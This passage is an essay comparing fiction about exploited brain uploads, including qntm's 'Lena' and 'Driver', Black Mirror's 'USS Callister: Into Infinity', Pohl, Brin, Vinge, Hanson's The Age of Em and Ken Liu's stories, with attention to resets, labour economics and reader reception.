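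"Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" (2019) uses something like the solution Sci-fi Interfaces proposes. A pop star's managers sell a talking doll with a copy of her mind inside. As Rinaldi explains, a software limiter suppresses her swearing and any opinion that doesn't suit her public image. When two sisters accidentally remove it, the doll is delighted that she can think again. For a manufacturer, a limiter has advantages over torture and lies, because a limited doll neither resists nor asks awkward questions about her original. The limiter works because the doll needs little of her mind to chat to teenagers and give make-up tips, but customers who want a business analysed, as Miguel's do, would need a copy with much more of its mind available.

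### An engineer who never goes home

"USS Callister: Into Infinity" (2025), the sequel to the 2017 episode, has a copy who does need his whole mind for the job. According to What to Watch's *Black Mirror season 7 episode 6 recap*, a flashback to twelve years earlier shows Daly struggling to build *Infinity* as fast as Walton wants. Walton uses a cloning device he has invested in, which has since been outlawed, to put a copy of Daly inside the game's engine. The copy, known as Bob, does nothing but code the game and could "work around the clock", as TV Obsessive's *Black Mirror S7E6 Recap* (2025) puts it. According to Horror Obsessive's *Clones Code and Consequence in Black Mirror* (2025), the device came from the pornography industry, which suggests that other businesses had already found a use for copied people.

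Twelve years later Bob is still in a simulation of the garage where Daly started the game. *Infinity* has 30 million players, who pay subscriptions and complain about rising prices. Bob is therefore a copied engineer whose unpaid work a company sells. No earlier episode had such a character, and he brings the series closer to "Lena" than anything before him.

Bob has a project that he cares about and nothing else to do, and nobody appears to torture him into coding. This puts him somewhere between Miguel and Greta's copy. His first visitor is Nanette Cole, one of the copies from the first episode, who comes to ask for his help. He agrees, but tries to keep a duplicate of her for company, and attacks her when she objects.

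Walton's enterprise is also much smaller and more fragile than the industry in "Lena". He had only one Daly, so he made one copy, whereas an operator in "Lena" would have run thousands. His enterprise is also a crime. Hatchett (2025), in *Black Mirror 'USS Callister*, notes that exposure would almost certainly mean prison for Walton, and the FBI eventually arrests him. By then Nanette has killed Bob in a struggle. Bob's death sets off a kill switch that deletes the game and all its backups, and Walton has no second Bob to replace him.

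## Copies that are used up and started again, before and after "Lena"

Unlike Walton, an operator in "Lena" always has another copy to start. The story gives enough figures to estimate how often operators need one.

### How long a Miguel lasts

On menial work, Miguel has a work ratio of 0.33, meaning that he works for a third of his subjective time. His work gets worse after 200 to 300 subjective hours, so an instance yields roughly 66 to 99 hours of good labour. At the speed of a living brain, an instance goes from waking to revolt in about two weeks. On hardware a hundred times faster, this takes three or four hours if the work is something like sorting pictures, but not if the instance is driving a forklift truck, which can't move a hundred times faster.

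A warehouse would therefore use up about 90 to 130 Miguels to keep one forklift running day and night for a year. Uploads made for this kind of work last much longer. They typically stay docile for thousands of hours and work at least half that time, so each supplies at least 1,000 hours of labour.

The technology allows longer lives. The longest-lived instance reaches a subjective age of 145 before its simulated brain dies, according to a line from the story quoted in a Goodreads review of *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*. Operators end most runs much earlier because a tired or rebellious Miguel is worth less to them than a fresh one.

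By the time of the article, copies of MMAcevedo have lived more than 152 billion subjective years in total. Acevedo died at 62, so this equals about 2.5 billion lives as long as his. Very few instances run for anywhere near that long, however. If every run had ended after 300 hours, the total would have required more than four trillion instances. The real number must be lower, since some instances run for years, but it is probably far larger than the number of people who have ever lived.

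### Why not save a trained copy?

Many readers with a technical background notice that operators in "Lena" apparently waste effort by putting an upload through the cooperation protocol each time they start it. TophWells, a commenter in stickynotememo's thread, found this odd. Operators could run the protocol once, save the result and start every later run from the saved copy. The world of "Lena" already allows this, since such a copy is a fork.

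For Miguel, the gain would be small, because his operators spend hardly any computing time persuading him, and a fork saved after fifty hours would have fifty fewer hours left before he tires. The objection is much stronger for the uploads that wake in a panic. An operator who red-washes the same mind every morning is cruel and also wastes money, and a business that cared only about cost would have stopped doing it. TophWells concluded that the story is a parable and that its technology is "contrived" to suit the parable.

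qntm's answer to readers who raised the point was that he left saved copies out partly because they would make MMAcevedo's life slightly better. That is a candid reply, and it sits awkwardly with his essay, which attributes the horror to ordinary commercial appetites. In this case commerce would have been a little kinder than the author. It would only have been a little kinder, though, because an upload saved after red-washing would wake up every time remembering it.

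### Pohl, Brin and Vinge

Writers imagined copied workers and nightly resets long before people had home computers. Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955) describes a chemical plant whose machines run on copies of human minds. Technicians strap down an expert petroleum chemist, scan his brain and transfer the pattern to as many machines as they like, so a dozen of him can run a plant around the clock. An explosion at the plant kills almost all of the 21,000 people in the neighbouring town. A businessman named Dorchin copies their dead brains into tiny robots and rebuilds the town on a table top to test advertising on them. Every morning Guy Burckhardt, an office worker, wakes on 15 June with no idea that he is dead. All day, people try to sell him freezers, cigarettes and chocolate bars. At midnight, maintenance crews erase the day from everyone's memory, and the next morning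 Dorchin tries a different campaign on the same people.

Dorchin talks much like the editors of "Lena". When one of the townspeople begs not to be punished, he is almost surprised by the idea, and he avoids damaging Burckhardt because Burckhardt is "too expensive". One of his staff explains that copying the townspeople was easier than copying the living because "the dead can't say no". But Pohl divides the idea between two groups of copies. The copied chemists work without tiring, so nobody needs to reset them, while the townspeople forget everything each night but are there to be sold things. Miguel is both kinds of copy at once, a worker with human limits that his operators get round by restarting him. Dorchin also has only one expensive robot for each person, which he has to clean and reuse. Pohl gives the history of only one copy whom Dorchin employs in the town, a woman of nearly sixty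 who agreed to the transfer in return for a young and beautiful body. She remembers every 15 June and wishes she could forget.

In David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002), people routinely use up copies of themselves. They imprint their minds on clay bodies, called dittos, which last about a day. The colour of the clay indicates the quality, so a cheap green ditto does the chores while a better grey one goes out on business. Albert Morris, a private detective, often has several working at once. Each remembers being Albert that morning and has to accept that this time he is the one made of clay. At the end of the day a ditto can go home and load its memories back into the original, which gives it a good reason to work even though its body is about to dissolve. A ditto who doesn't get home, or whose day Albert doesn't want, loses everything, and one green abandons his chores and goes to the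 beach. *Kiln People* therefore already has the disposable worker who wakes up to find he is the copy. It lacks the theft in "Lena", since the person giving the orders is usually the person who was copied. Dittos also don't go out of date, because Albert makes new ones from himself as he is that day. In "Lena", Miguel's copies will never have their memories loaded back into an original, and their operators have been starting them from the same morning for decades.

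Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" (2003) comes closest to "Lena". Dixie Mae has finished a week's training and is on her first day of answering customers' questions at LotsaTech, a software company. She is keen to do well and glad to have the whole afternoon to find out how a speech program might cope with Norwegian vowels. Then an e-mail arrives with details of her childhood that no stranger should know. She goes looking for the sender and, with people from other offices, works out that they are all uploads. The professor who gave them what seemed to be job tests has copied them, and he resets Dixie Mae at the end of each day. Customers get patient, careful answers because she is always new to the job.

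This is almost exactly how operators use Miguel. They too depend on a good mood that could not last, and Dixie Mae's customers, like those in qntm's essay, send in a request and see only the reply. But Vinge's workers can fight back, because they find a way to pass messages from one run to the next. Each group can then start with a little more knowledge than the last. The blogger jmtd explains in *Vernor Vinge* that the title refers to a web cookie, the data a website uses to recognise a returning visitor. Vinge's villain also has a secret to protect, so it matters that the workers discover it. In "Lena", Miguel has no secret to expose, since the details are in an encyclopedia, and none of his instances manages to leave the next one a note. qntm's list of influences includes none of these three works.

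### Why Hanson's copies want to work

Robin Hanson's non-fiction book *The Age of Em* (2016) uses standard economics to work out what a society of uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), would be like. His central argument starts from the fact that a trained worker is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. If it costs a million dollars to scan and train one good accountant, and a dollar an hour to run a copy, the training adds a dollar to the price of each hour when spread over a million hours of work, but only a tenth of a cent when spread over a billion. As long as the wage is higher than the running cost, somebody can profit by making another copy. The new copies compete with those already working, and the wage falls until it barely covers the computing. Human beings can't live on that wage, so Hanson expects them to depend on investments and other property.

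Hanson thinks that most ems would work on such terms willingly rather than as slaves. Employers could choose from billions of people and would need only the few hundred who were best at their jobs and happiest to work long hours. They would make enormous numbers of copies of those people and hardly any of people who resented the work. Hanson also expects ems to make short-lived copies of themselves for a single task. Such a copy can think of its end as something like forgetting an afternoon, because another copy with nearly all the same memories will carry on. An owner would gain little by enslaving these workers, since their wages are already close to what it costs to keep them running. In this economy, saving a trained worker at its best and reusing it is normal practice, as TophWells thought it should be.

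Hanson's selection argument explains why the copies would agree to work. It gives less reason to think the work would be good for them, since employers would be choosing people partly for how much they could put up with. It also causes a problem for "Lena", where Miguel stays in use partly because nobody has to pay a licence fee for him. Operators still have to pay for computing, and they must run Miguel for three hours to get one hour of menial work, compared with two hours for an upload that works half the time. For that work, Miguel is cheaper only if the rival's licence costs more than an hour of computing per hour worked. A seller with billions of hours to license could easily charge less than that and still get rich. qntm could answer that owners of good images keep their prices high, or that customers value Miguel's predictability, but in Hanson's market Miguel would probably have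 lost most of his menial jobs long ago.

### Does a forklift need a childhood?

Ordinary software may be a more serious competitor. To steer a forklift with a whole human brain, the computer has to simulate the driver's memories of school and his wish for a comfortable chair, and it has to keep simulating him for the two-thirds of the time when he isn't driving. A program that could only drive would never revolt and would need far less computing.

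Hanson deals with this by assuming that brain emulation arrives before software that can do most human jobs. He expects ems to use ordinary programs as tools where those are cheaper, and to do the remaining work themselves. If the software comes first, much of his forecast fails. "Lena" needs a similar assumption, but qntm doesn't state it, and his list of jobs makes it hard to accept. By 2031 engineers know enough to run a complete human mind, yet decades later customers still need one to move boxes around a warehouse. Analysing a business is a better use for Miguel, because he can notice things that nobody thought to ask about.

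The menial half of the workloading industry therefore looks weak as a prediction. It makes more sense as a comment on present-day work, which is how qntm's essay describes it. Pohl's chemists are easier to excuse, since very few readers in 1955 would have known what software was.

### "Driver"

qntm's sequel, "Driver", is another dry report about a brain image, but this upload's job is to manage other uploads. In his review on Goodreads, Oleksandr Zholud quotes the reason they need managing, which is that they tend to get stuck in boredom or confusion, in "non-functional protest states" or in "permanent blue/red condition loops". The last phrase suggests that the treatment meant to make an upload cooperate can itself leave it useless.

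Replacement looks less simple in "Driver" than in "Lena". Starting a new instance may cost almost nothing, but somebody has to notice that the old one has failed, and with millions running, human supervisors would be slow and expensive. The industry therefore copies a supervisor as well. The title fits because a driver is both software that controls a device and a person who makes slaves work.

Reviewers disagree about how much the sequel adds. A Call to Reason review of *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* praises the sequel for the same practicality and dark humour as the first story, while Aiden Aprt, on Goodreads, saw little substance or purpose in it. The idea is strong, however. The people who deceive and coerce Miguel in "Lena" are presumably living humans who might one day feel ashamed or quit, whereas an operator can choose an upload that does neither.

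### Copies whom somebody misses

Several years before "Lena", Ken Liu wrote about companies that exploit uploads. In "The Gods Will Not Be Chained" (2014), a girl named Maddie receives messages from a stranger who turns out to be her dead father. As he was dying, his employer scanned his brain to keep his skill as an engineer. The story and its sequel of the same year, "The Gods Will Not Be Slain", follow what happens when uploads like him escape. The company has the same motive as the customers in "Lena", but Liu's engineer has a daughter who recognises him and wants him back.

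The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), which Craig Silverstein developed from Liu's stories, shows the working conditions much more explicitly. A businessman has an engineer, Vinod Chanda, abducted and scanned, which kills him, then puts the upload to work in a simulated office and resets him to keep him working. Like Vinge's office workers, Chanda finds out, and he later takes violent revenge. The series began after "Lena" came out and has much in common with it, but the shared elements could just as easily have come from Liu.

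One university class read both "Lena" and Liu's stories. *Technologies of Immortality* (2024), a blog post by the teacher, reports how the students ranked the course readings. "Lena" came last by both mean and median, and nobody put it first. Liu's two 2014 stories, ranked as a pair, came eighth, and six students chose them as their favourite. The teacher admired "Lena" and taught it alongside a book about Henrietta Lacks, but most of the class struggled with its encyclopedia format.

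The last of the Maddie stories, from 2015, did almost as badly with the students as "Lena", though it has a character to care about. Their favourite was Will McIntosh's "Bridesicle" (2009), in which men pay to revive frozen women who agree to marry them. It too is about people with no money of their own whose existence depends on a customer, but its heroine can describe what that is like. The list in *Technologies of Immortality* also includes Channing Ren's "Resurrection" (2020), published the year before "Lena". In it, a military engineer dies in battle, and the army copies his mind into an artificial body. He gets about two weeks with his grieving mother before he has to return to the front.

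### Since 2025

Bong Joon-ho's film *Mickey 17* (2025), based on a novel by Edward Ashton, applies the idea to the most dangerous jobs on a space colony. Mickey Barnes, fleeing a loan shark, signs up as an "Expendable" without reading the paperwork. Scientists expose him to radiation and infect him with a local virus until they have a vaccine. Each time he dies, a machine prints a new body and loads his saved memories into it, so he knows how his employers treat him. His colleagues keep asking him what it feels like to die. The colony forbids two Mickeys to exist at once, which prevents the competition between copies that Hanson's argument depends on. The ban becomes the main problem of the plot when the crew wrongly assumes that the seventeenth Mickey is dead and prints an eighteenth.

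The clearest suggestion that "Lena" influenced another story comes from an early 2026 discussion of *That Shape Had None*, a horror story published online. Its subtitle refers to substrate independence, the idea that a mind could run on something other than a brain. One reader, varjag, guessed that "Lena" was among its inspirations and that the author had tried to write science fiction in the manner of H. P. Lovecraft, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence from the author. Another reader thought the story made the same points as "Lena" in five times as many words.
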